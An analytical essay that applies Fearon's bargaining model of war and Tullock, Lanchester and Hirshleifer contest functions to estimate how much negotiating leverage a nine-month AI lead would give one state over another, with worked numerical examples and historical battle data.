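# Bargaining Models of War and the Leverage an AI Lead Would Give

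## The bargaining model of war and what leverage means in it

Bargaining models of war are political science models that treat war as a failure to agree. Two states dispute something, either could fight for it, and each compares any proposed settlement with what it expects to get by fighting. Political scientists use these models mainly to explain why wars begin and end, but they can also be used to work out what a military advantage is worth in negotiations. If one state gets well ahead of another in artificial intelligence, and the lead makes it stronger in war, the models can help work out what it could make the other state concede and when the attempt would end in war.

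In a simple example, one state (the leader) is nine months ahead of another (the rival) in AI. "Leader" here refers to the state, and the people who govern it are called its rulers or its government. The two states dispute a prize worth 1, which could be territory, influence over a third country or the terms of trade. Each now holds half, so the leader's status quo share, meaning the part of the prize it holds before bargaining begins, is 0.5. War costs, meaning what a side loses by fighting whoever wins, are 0.1 for each state, in the same units as the prize.

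### The bargaining range

The standard version of the model comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon starts from the puzzle that states keep fighting wars even though wars take lives and money. A war ends in some division of the disputed thing, and both sides would have done better to agree to that division at the outset and avoid the losses. They can't know the result beforehand, but they do know that fighting will bring losses. So even a state that expects to gain from war has a reason to look for a deal that gives it as much without the fight. Historians often explain a war by saying that a government thought the gamble worth taking, but Fearon thinks this leaves unexplained why the government failed to get such a deal.

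He illustrates this with two people who can share $100 if they agree on a split. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each (half of $100, minus the $20), so both would be better off with any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31.

Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014), a set of university lecture notes, derives the general form from the least each side would demand and the most it would concede. Let p be the leader's chance of winning, and assume that the winner takes the whole prize. The leader's war costs are c_A and the rival's are c_B.

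- The leader expects p from a war on average, less its costs. It turns down any peaceful share below p − c_A.
- The rival wins with probability 1 − p, so it expects 1 − p − c_B. It turns down any settlement that leaves it with less, which means it will let the leader have up to p + c_B and no more.

Everything between p − c_A and p + c_B is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. With costs of 0.1 each, the example gives these numbers:

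| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Most the rival concedes | Position of the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | inside the range |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | below the range |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 (all there is) | below the range |

The distance between the two limits is the sum of the two sides' war costs, 0.2 here, unless one of the limits would fall outside the prize. Better odds for the leader shift the range in its favour without widening it. In the last row, even a rival that is certain to lose may keep up to 0.1, because the leader would rather concede that much than fight a war. Slantchev makes the general point that a sure loser keeps some bargaining power as long as it can still make winning costly for its opponent.

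The costs of war are measured relative to the stakes. As Fearon notes, two states with little to gain from beating each other therefore have high costs even if they expect little damage. A cost of 0.1 means that both sides care a good deal about what they are fighting over.

The result requires few other assumptions. There must be one true probability of victory, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Neither government can be so fond of risk that it would prefer an even chance at all or nothing to a sure half of the prize (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been). The prize must also be divisible, at least once the parties can add money or concessions on other issues. Slantchev adds that peace must cost less than war. If two states have to arm heavily every year to maintain a settlement, the cost can be large enough to make the bargaining range disappear.

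If a range nearly always exists, something else must explain war. Fearon finds two explanations convincing, private information and commitment problems. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Because each side has reasons to bluff or conceal, the two may never find a settlement that both would have accepted. A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it. Fearon is more doubtful about a third explanation, indivisible prizes, since states can usually pay each other, trade or take turns.

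### What counts as leverage

The leverage that matters for an AI lead is the improvement in terms a state can obtain because its prospects in a war have improved. Measuring it means keeping the negotiation the same and changing only those prospects. In the version of the game that Fearon analyses, one state imposes a new division and the other either accepts it or fights. If neither has secrets, the first state takes as much as the other will accept without fighting. At p = 0.5 the leader could take 0.6, and at p = 0.7 it could take 0.8, so its leverage is 0.2. Compared with an even split, the leader gains 0.3, but a third of that gain comes from moving first, and it could have had that part without an AI lead.

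A side's prospects in a war depend on its costs as well as its odds of winning. A cyber campaign that doubled the rival's war costs to 0.2, and left p at 0.7, would raise the most the rival would concede from 0.8 to 0.9. If the leader halved its own costs, say by sending drones in place of soldiers, the least it would accept would rise from 0.6 to 0.65. Both changes improve the leader's bargaining position, but only the first raises the most it could extract.

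A state can also get better terms by persuading its rival that a settlement is fair, which changes what the rival wants, or by adding money or technology to the deal. These gains don't come from leverage in the narrow sense if the rival would have agreed to the same terms with the military balance unchanged. A single case can involve both payment and leverage. The United States bought Louisiana from France, but Fearon mentions that military threats in the US Senate seem to have made Napoleon keener to sell. People also use "leverage" more loosely. Fearon himself writes of the "bargaining leverage" that Iraq might have gained over oil importers by holding Kuwait. That economic pressure falls outside the narrow definition because it would have worked without any change in the odds of a war.

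The distinction matters for AI because a lead might help with all of these at once. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from an American security think tank, lists five ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, could shift power between the United States and China. They are economic growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and downstream political effects. Only the military capabilities directly affect the odds of winning a war. Economic growth affects those odds slowly, by letting a state spend more on arms, and in the meantime it gives the state more to pay with. Influence over information is mostly persuasion. So a forecast that AI will make a country far more powerful may be right and still imply little leverage.

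### Gradual gains or thresholds

A power shift is a change over time in one side's chance of winning a war, and an AI-driven power shift is one caused by a lead in AI. In the example, p goes from 0.5 to 0.7. The 0.7 is an assumption rather than a result of the bargaining model, and people who have studied the matter disagree about how large such a shift could be. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one and produce new weapons or devastating cyberattacks. It also discusses the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. In the model, p would have to rise close to 1 and stay there, and war would have to cost the leader very little. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible. In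 *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Weisiger expects real military advantages but thinks they are uncertain and easy to overstate, since opponents adapt.

The scholar who developed the baseline model argues in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI would give a state only limited coercive leverage against nuclear powers, because they can respond to threats to their vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. Accepting the bargaining logic therefore doesn't commit anyone to a high estimate of the leverage AI would give, since the disagreement is about the values put into the model.

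Governments' beliefs about those numbers can matter as much as the true values. A rival that wrongly put the leader's chances at 0.7 would still prefer conceding 0.75 to fighting. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, whatever it can really do.

In Fearon's game the leader takes p + c_B, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, each extra hundredth on its chance of winning brings it an extra hundredth of the prize. Slantchev instead asks whether either side would fight to change the existing division. If that division lies inside the bargaining range, neither would, and whichever side stands to lose from a revision can refuse it. An even split is stable for this reason when p is 0.5, but not when p is 0.7. The leader would then rather fight than keep 0.5, while the rival would rather concede than fight,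 so the rival has to let the leader have at least 0.6. Slantchev shows that both sides cannot be dissatisfied at once, so the rival has no counter-demand to make. At some value of p between 0.5 and 0.7, the rival goes from conceding nothing to conceding something. Whether a modest AI lead would bring modest gains, or none until it crossed some threshold, depends on which of these models is closer to how states behave.

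### What the model leaves out

The model treats each state as a single rational decision-maker. Fearon acknowledges this simplification and says that the factors he leaves out, such as rulers who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the harm, are very important in practice.

Suppose winning a war would bring the ruler of the leading state a personal benefit worth 0.4, perhaps a secure hold on office, on top of the prize. At p = 0.7, war is then worth 0.7 × 1.4 − 0.1 = 0.88 to that ruler. The rival concedes at most 0.8, so no bargaining range remains. Slantchev adds that fear of losing office can also push a ruler to gamble on war. Domestic politics can also rule out settlements that the model counts as available. Princes once bought and sold provinces, as Fearon points out, but nationalism made that much harder for later governments.

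Users of the model should worry most about its omission of misperception. If the leader's government puts the leader's chance of winning at 0.7 and the rival's government puts it at 0.4, the leader wants at least 0.6, the rival offers at most 0.5, and no deal is acceptable to both. Private information could produce such a gap between two rational governments, but Fearon suspects that misjudgement may be the more common cause, and he has some evidence. Rational governments should lower their estimate of their own military chances when an opponent unexpectedly stands firm. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although governments often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. AI leaves plenty of room for such misjudgement, and Weisiger expects military AI to destabilise politics only if governments come to believe inflated claims about it.

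Weisiger also gives a reason to doubt that the winner takes the whole prize. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, and the cause was not a lack of military power. If victory gave the leader only half the value of the prize, a war at p = 0.7 would be worth 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.25 to the leader. An even split would be worth 0.5, so the leader would have no reason to fight instead of accepting one. In that case, the simple model greatly overstates the leader's leverage.

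Fearon's reason for starting with this model is that nobody can say how much irrationality or domestic politics contributed to a war without knowing what rational states would have done instead. He concedes that states always have secrets and never have a world government above them, so these facts alone cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. Specific versions of the model do better because they tie the outcome to things that vary, such as the size of a power shift relative to the costs of fighting.

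Researchers on AI have borrowed the approach for similar reasons. Patell and Guest adapt games from Fearon and from the political scientist Robert Powell to a contest over powerful AI, though they acknowledge that those games lack some of the contest's characteristic features. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions, and cites game theory's role in early thinking about nuclear weapons. The modest case for the baseline is that anyone who claims a nine-month lead would let a state dictate terms has to say how the lead changes p and the costs of war. The nuclear precedent is not evidence that the resulting numbers will be right.

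Working out what terms a nine-month AI lead would win takes several steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest. The lead has to become a military advantage, the advantage has to change the odds of winning, and the odds have to change what the rival will concede. These steps are enough for two states that have no nuclear weapons, know each other's strength and ignore the future. The analysis then has to account for nuclear retaliation, which changes how much even the winner would lose in a war. It must also cover a rival that expects to grow weaker, AI capability that the rival cannot see, what both sides learn once fighting starts, and other AI powers that may take sides. Past crises and wars provide a check on the results, which can then be used to judge claims about what an AI lead would gain.

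## From a lead in AI to a military advantage

A state can have the best AI in the world and an army that barely uses it. The outcome of a war depends on the effective-power ratio, which is the AI leader's military strength divided by the rival's, including what AI adds to each. Two equal forces without AI have a ratio of 1. If AI then doubles the effectiveness of a quarter of the leader's units, and the rival's units have none, the ratio rises to 1.25. A formula called a contest success function then converts the two sides' strengths into a probability of winning.

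To work out the ratio, an analyst has to know how far ahead the leader is in AI, how much AI adds to a unit that has it, and how many units on each side have it. Public comparisons of the United States and China mostly cover only how far ahead the leader is, and they disagree even on that.

### Months, percentages and points

The usual measure of a lead is the number of months the rival takes to match the leader's best model. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and every model at the top of it since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. The nine-month lead in the example is therefore a little longer than average, though the actual lead may be growing toward it. In late November 2026, Ahmed reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions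 are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American export controls. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* described a Chinese model that had reached the level of an earlier American one within 93 days.

Percentage gaps make the lead look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June was 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily gave about 3% and called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026), although the Stanford figure reported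 in April was lower. These figures can't be read as a trend because they don't come from a single consistent measure. A small percentage gap can also take a long time to close if the last few points on a test are the hardest to gain.

Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a nine-month lag corresponds to about 10.5 points. It estimates that progress was only about half as fast in the two years before the pace picked up in 2024, when the same lag would have corresponded to between 5 and 6 points. The difference in what the two sides' models can do can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays constant.

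Converting points into months doesn't always work. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include Moonshot's, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take nearly seven months. Such mismatches arise partly because developers release models in jumps. A lagging model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leading one, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so the answer depends on whether the analyst counts from the next model up, the next model down or a line fitted through all of them. More fundamentally, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no AI index has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. Ten points near the top may represent a much bigger improvement than ten points lower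 down, or a smaller one.

For military purposes, which task the models are compared on matters more than any of this. In July 2026 the American and British governments' AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on Moonshot's model at the time. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the general gap in June at only 6%. The cyber result is a better guide to the balance in cyber operations, but it still compares models on test problems. A state attacking a defended network also needs access, intelligence about the target and people who can exploit a successful break-in.

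### What computing power measures

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A state's share of the world's computing power looks like a firmer measure, since chips are physical objects, and it would be convenient if that share could serve as a proxy.

Evidence from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes that harder to defend. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute had usually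 been too high.

Kaplan also compared models' final abilities with how well they predicted text after pretraining, the first and traditionally most expensive stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, while o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers, had added a great deal that pretraining results didn't show.

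So an analyst who judged Anthropic's strength from its training runs would probably have overestimated its computing power and underestimated how much the company got out of it. An analyst could misjudge a rival state in the same way. Suppose the leader has three times the rival's computing power, but the rival's methods get twice as much out of each operation. The leader's advantage in training is then 1.5 to 1. Better methods might also put a leader further ahead than its chips alone would. A lead in methods may not last as long, since a rival can copy or steal a method more easily than a data centre.

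Computing power still matters, and Kaplan ranks it among the most important resources for AI research. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his made-up example, one design makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs four times as efficient, so a state with few chips would gain little from stealing it. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

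Computing power also limits how many copies of a model a state can run at once. If two states had identical models but one had a third of the other's chips, that state would be at a disadvantage in a cyber campaign that depended on running thousands of copies to look for software flaws. A state's share of computing power is probably a better guide to how much AI it can use in a war than to how good that AI is.

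### Getting AI into the armed forces

The share of units that have useful AI is the closest measure of what should go into the ratio, but it leaves out how good the AI is and whether the troops trust it or know how to use it. A government will also usually know its own share much better than its rival's.

This share can stay low for years after a breakthrough. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. People would still have to build the factories and settle many small policy questions before the drones existed, and then make thousands more decisions before a military could use them. People in different parts of the organisation want different things and know things that others don't. Fearon contrasts this with problems such as protein folding, where a computed answer can lead almost at once to a new drug. He sees no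 reason to think that greater intelligence would remove the limits on coordinating large numbers of people.

The delay has several parts:

- Production requires factories, components and skilled workers, and a rush of orders can exhaust the supply of any of them.
- Procurement includes budgets, contracts and safety tests. A model may be two generations old by the time the military has approved it.
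- Training takes soldiers and machines away from other duties, and the instructors have to learn the system first.
- Doctrine, the accepted way of fighting, determines what commanders do with the new equipment, including when a machine may fire without asking.

Some of this work can be done in parallel, and much of it isn't needed for software that runs on existing computers. A nine-month lead could therefore matter sooner in cyber operations or intelligence analysis than in tank warfare. Fearon thinks that if only one side could find every hostile intrusion and disable its opponent's command systems, its conventional forces could become much stronger, at least for a short time, though he doesn't know if such an ability is realistic.

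Research on earlier technologies also suggests that the inventor doesn't always benefit most. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. High costs favour states that are already powerful. Having to reorganise deeply can favour newcomers, who have fewer established habits and careers to protect. AI could spread quickly or slowly, because copying a model is cheap but using it well may mean changing who makes decisions.

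Militaries have recently adopted drones and autonomous weapons quickly in some cases and slowly in others. In August 2023 the United States announced its Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. He expects the first states to exploit AI on the battlefield to make similar gains, which he considers real but not very new in military history. The drone cases show that early adopters can gain a battlefield advantage, but not that a few months' lead in AI models would produce one, since Azerbaijan and Ukraine gained theirs by buying and using equipment.

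### The nine-month lead worked through

Suppose the leader and the rival have equal forces before AI, and a unit with AI fights as well as two without it. Each state equips its units with AI at a steady pace and takes 36 months to equip them all. The leader starts in month 0 and the rival in month 9. Each side's strength is 1 plus the share of its units that have AI, and the effective-power ratio is the leader's strength divided by the rival's.

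| Month | Leader's units with AI | Rival's units with AI | Effective-power ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 25% | 0% | 1.25 |
| 18 | 50% | 25% | 1.20 |
| 36 | 100% | 75% | 1.14 |
| 45 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The ratio peaks in month 9, when the leader's force is 25% stronger than the rival's. AI doubles a unit's effectiveness, but three-quarters of the leader's units still lack it at that point. After that, both sides equip units at the same pace. The leader stays a quarter of its force ahead, but the ratio falls as the rival's total strength grows. The leader runs out of units to equip in month 36, and the rival draws level nine months later.

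With these assumptions, the peak equals 1 plus the lead divided by the time it takes to equip everyone, or 1 + 9/36 = 1.25. A nine-month lead is a small fraction of the three years that fielding takes, but it would be a large fraction if fielding took only one year.

| Change to the example | Peak ratio | Month of peak | Ratio returns to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 9 | month 45 |
| Both sides equip everyone in 12 months | 1.75 | 9 | month 21 |
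| Only the leader speeds up, to 18 months | 1.60 | 18 | month 45 |
| The lead grows to 18 months before the rival starts | 1.50 | 18 | month 54 |
| The leader slows down, to 60 months | 1.15 | 9 | month 22.5, then falls below 1 |

When both sides field weapons faster, the leader's advantage is larger but lasts a much shorter time. The leader does better if it alone speeds up, so Fearon suspects that AI's most important military effect could be on the defence industry. A state that used AI to build and deliver weapons far more efficiently than anyone else would gain more than one that only had the better model. He thinks success would depend more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

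The last row shows why benchmark scores can be a misleading measure of military strength. A leader that takes five years to equip its forces loses its advantage in less than two years, even though it started nine months earlier and its AI is just as good. By month 45 the ratio is 0.875, and the state that was behind in AI has the stronger military.

AI that speeds up its own development could lengthen the lead, as in the fourth row, and could also keep improving the AI in units that already have it. Suppose that by month 36 the leader's AI quadruples a unit's effectiveness and reaches the whole force as a software update, while the rival's AI still only doubles it. The ratio is then 4/1.75, or about 2.3. It falls to 2 by month 45, when the rival has finished equipping its forces, and stays there until the rival's AI improves. This case should worry a rival most, but it requires existing drones,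 vehicles and troops to make full use of each new model without further production or training.

The strength of this feedback today is disputed. The independent evaluator METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the company would also have had good reason to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments, and that AI's share falls below half after accounting for this. If Tadepalli is right, a rival that copied the leader's models would not get the same acceleration unless it also had the chips to run those experiments.

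### A rival that keeps moving

Some forecasts of AI dominance describe the leader's progress in detail but assume that the rival makes none. In the example, this assumption accounts for almost all of the leader's apparent advantage. The rival would face a ratio of 2 from month 36 onwards if it never equipped any units, but it faces a ratio of 1.14 in that month if it starts nine months late.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated methods of distillation, or training Chinese models on the output of American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The leader therefore has some control over the size of its lead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's capabilities into those based on its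 own chips, talent and data and those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. If the leader cut off distillation, the nine-month lead might grow. If it slowed its own work, the rival would have less to copy, so the lead might shrink by less than a simple projection implies.

A rival can also respond without better AI, for example by hiding or dispersing its forces, using decoys, or hardening its communications against cyberattack. If measures like these halved what AI added to each of the leader's units, the peak ratio would fall from 1.25 to 1.125. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war once more than one state has it, because attackers have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. If so, a leader that must take territory would gain less from a given lead than one that only has to hold it, and a single ratio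 would not describe both cases well.

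## From military advantage to the odds of winning a war

In the worked example, the leader's effective-power ratio peaks at 1.25 in month 9. A contest success function converts that ratio into a chance of winning. Researchers mostly use two formulas for this function, and each has a parameter that sets how much a strength advantage affects the odds. Depending on which plausible value is used, the nine-month lead either barely improves on an even chance or makes the leader the clear favourite.

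### The ratio form

The more popular formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. If the leader's strength is x and the rival's is y, the leader wins with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here m is the decisiveness parameter, which sets how sharply a strength advantage raises the odds of winning. Its effect is easier to see with the formula rewritten as odds:

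p / (1 − p) = (x / y)^m

A state twice as strong as its opponent has two-to-one odds of winning if m is 1, and eight-to-one odds if m is 3. The table applies the same calculation to ratios from the worked example.

| Effective-power ratio | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 (month 36) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 1.25 (month 9) | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 1.75 (month 9, if both sides equip everyone in a year) | 0.64 | 0.84 | above 0.99 |
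| 2.00 (month 36, if the rival never adopts AI) | 0.67 | 0.89 | above 0.99 |

At its peak, the nine-month lead adds 6 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning if m is 1 and 16 points if m is 3. The bargaining example assumed that this chance rose to 0.7, which would require an m of about 3.8 at this ratio.

Once a state is ahead, further increases in strength add less and less to its chance of winning. With m at 3, going from equal strength to twice the rival's raises the leader's chance from 0.5 to 0.89, but doubling its strength again adds less than 0.1.

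### When the stronger side always wins

As m rises, the curve gets steeper around equal strength, until the slightest advantage guarantees victory. This extreme case corresponds to an older model of combat that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published during the First World War. Each side loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax

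Let x and y be the numbers of soldiers the leader and the rival have, and a and b the rates at which each side's soldiers disable enemies. The leader wins if ax² is greater than by², which is why this is known as the square law. If 1,000 soldiers meet 800 of equal quality, the larger force wipes out the smaller and has 600 left (the square root of 1,000² − 800²). In the model, an advantage of only 1.25 to 1 in numbers therefore makes the leader's victory certain.

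Numbers matter more than quality under the square law, because an extra soldier both adds fire and gives the enemy another target. If AI lets a drone destroy targets twice as fast but makes it no harder to shoot down, that drone is worth about 1.4 ordinary drones rather than two. Lanchester also proposed a linear law for fighting in which soldiers can't concentrate their fire, for instance because the enemy is hidden. Under that law, the faster drone would be worth two ordinary ones. The worked example assumed that a unit with AI fights as well as two without it, so an analyst using that figure has to know what the AI improves.

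Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, treats Lanchester's result as the limit of the ratio form as m goes to infinity. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, thinks this can mislead because Lanchester's equations approximate a process that includes chance. The approximation works best for large armies that aren't evenly matched, and in a close fight the smaller side could well win. Hwang notes that two studies found the equations consistent with the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945, but one battle can't show that the larger force always wins.

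The equations also show how a weaker army can win. If the force of 1,000 splits in half and the force of 800 can fight each half in turn, the 800 win with about 370 left. An AI system that helped commanders find and attack isolated units could therefore matter more than its effect on any single unit would suggest.

### Luck and the shape of the curve

Both formulas can be derived from a simple model of luck. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a contest in which each side's performance depends on its strength and a random disturbance, and the better performance wins. In a war, the disturbance might be bad weather, a commander's mistake or a weapon that fails in its first real use. If luck multiplies each side's strength and has a particular statistical distribution, the chance of winning follows the ratio form. More luck means a lower m and a flatter curve. When m is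 near zero, each side has about an even chance regardless of strength, and when m is very high, the stronger side almost always wins.

The values in the table imply that luck plays a large part in war. In half of all wars, luck would shift the balance of strength toward one side or the other by more than a factor of three if m is 1, and by more than a factor of 1.44 if m is 3. Even the smaller shift exceeds the leader's advantage of 1.25, which is why the leader would lose about one war in three when m is 3.

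AI might make war more or less predictable. Better surveillance and planning could reduce the role of luck, which would raise m. But fighting with systems never used in a major war might bring more surprises, at least at first. Predictability favors a leader with a modest advantage, so a rival has some reason to disrupt the leader's information, even if doing so destroys no weapons.

Wars can also end in a draw, and Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula that allows for this by adding a constant to the bottom of the fraction. If m is 1 and the constant equals the rival's strength, a leader with a ratio of 1.25 wins with probability 0.38, loses with probability 0.31 and draws with probability 0.31. Without the possibility of a draw, the same leader would win with probability 0.56.

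### Terrain, information and refuge

Hirshleifer proposed a formula in which the gap between the two sides' strengths matters, instead of the ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(y − x)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and k corresponds to m in the ratio form. Suppose each side starts with a strength of 100 and k is 0.04. If AI raises the leader's strength to 125, the leader wins with probability 0.73. If both armies then double in size, to 250 and 200, the leader's probability of winning rises to 0.88. In the ratio form, the doubling would leave that probability unchanged.

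The two formulas also give different answers for how long an AI lead stays useful. In the worked example, both armies grow stronger from month 9 to month 36, while the leader's advantage stays at a quarter of its original force. If m is 3 and k is chosen so that both formulas give the leader a 0.66 chance of winning in month 9, its chance in month 36 is 0.60 under the ratio form and still 0.66 under the difference form.

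Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit a featureless battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness. The stronger side can then find and destroy what the weaker side has left. The difference form fits better when the losing side can retreat to mountains or other refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. AI could change which formula fits a given war, since drones don't get tired and better sensors would make hiding harder, though a large country with dispersed forces would probably still have places to hide.

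Terrain can also favour the defender without giving anyone a refuge. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) allows for this by giving each side's strength a weight. If the rival is defending its own territory and its strength counts double, the leader's chance at a ratio of 1.25 falls from 0.66 to 0.49 with m at 3, which eliminates the whole advantage from the nine-month lead. Defenders usually have some advantage of this kind, but the double weight is only an illustration.

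### Giving in without a fight

States sometimes surrender without fighting, which Hirshleifer considered a serious problem for the ratio form. In that formula, a state that commits no forces loses everything to an opponent that commits a single soldier. So if the rival surrendered, the leader would need only a token force to take the whole prize. But the rival would do better to fight a token force than to surrender to it, so under the ratio form it would never surrender.

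In the difference form, a side that commits nothing can still expect to keep something, because even an unopposed victor has trouble finding and extracting everything of value. Hirshleifer allows p to mean either a chance of winning or a share of the prize. In one of his examples, with k at 0.04, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, measured in the same units as military effort. The side that values it more commits about 66 units. The other does best by committing none, and is left with about 7% of the prize. If the prize is worth 100 to both, neither commits anything and they share it equally, because a little more force would gain a side no more than the effort it required.

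Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, works out what happens when neither peace nor submission is stable. The result is either insurgency or war. In an insurgency, the stronger side keeps a fixed force in the field, while the weaker side switches unpredictably between doing nothing and attacking with a larger force than its opponent's. In a war, both sides vary their effort unpredictably.

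In this model, an AI lead gives a state more fighting power for each unit of effort. With k still at 0.04 and a prize worth 75 to each side, the two sides start at peace. If AI makes the leader's forces 25% more effective, they stay at peace and share the prize equally. The leader's odds of winning a war rise smoothly as its forces improve, but it gains nothing until the improvement passes a third. Beyond that point, the leader deploys its forces and the rival gives in, which leaves the leader with 67% of the prize if its forces are 50% more effective and 79% if they are twice as effective.

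Ewerhart assumes that the two sides can't negotiate or have already failed to agree, so these shares aren't terms that a leader could expect from bargaining. The model is more useful for showing that submission may not last. If the weaker side's weapons get cheaper, submission can turn into insurgency and then into war. Ewerhart suggests a possible example in North America, where the fur trade made firearms affordable for Native Americans from the early 17th century. A rival that copied the leader's AI and built cheap drones could also move from submission to insurgency and then to war.

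### What old battles say about m

Hwang tested which formula fits real fighting, using two sets of battles. The first covers 315 battles in 17th-century Europe and gives the number of soldiers on each side and the winner. Every battle has a winner and a loser, so Hwang chose at random which side's result to count. The second has 188 observations from the Second World War. It gives only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, a broader measure than the number of soldiers, so Hwang could not test the difference form on it.

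| | 17th-century Europe | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 315 | 188 |
| Estimated m in the ratio form | 0.70 | 3.42 |
| Results the ratio form predicted correctly | 68% | 84% |
| Results the difference form predicted correctly | 65% | could not be tested |
| Leader's chance of winning at a ratio of 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Leader's chance of winning at a ratio of 2 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

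The last two rows apply Hwang's estimates to the worked example. In the 17th century, an army twice the size of its opponent's would have lost almost four battles in ten. In the Second World War, a side with twice the combat power would have lost fewer than one in ten.

For the earlier battles, the ratio form predicted only slightly more results than the difference form. Hwang has better evidence for the ratio form from a more general formula that includes both as special cases. The formula becomes the difference form when one parameter is 0 and the ratio form when it is 1. Hwang estimated the parameter at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, but calls the conclusion tentative. Jia and Skaperdas warn that researchers in other fields have needed unrealistic amounts of data to tell similar formulas apart.

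Part of the rise from 0.70 to 3.42 may come from the different measures, so it may not be a trend that would lead to an even higher m in a war fought with AI. A count of soldiers leaves out their weapons and training, so an army that looks weaker by that count may be the stronger one, which makes the outcome look more like luck than it was. The estimate for the Second World War is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1 to 4.7. At a ratio of 1.25, that interval would put the leader's chance between 0.61 and 0.74.

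The main American dataset on battles has other problems. The historians who compiled it already knew who had won, which Jia and Skaperdas point out might have led them to credit the winner with better morale. Jia and Skaperdas also cite a study that found this bias wasn't severe. Commanders also send in more troops or withdraw them depending on how the fighting is going, so troop strength can be a result of success as well as a cause.

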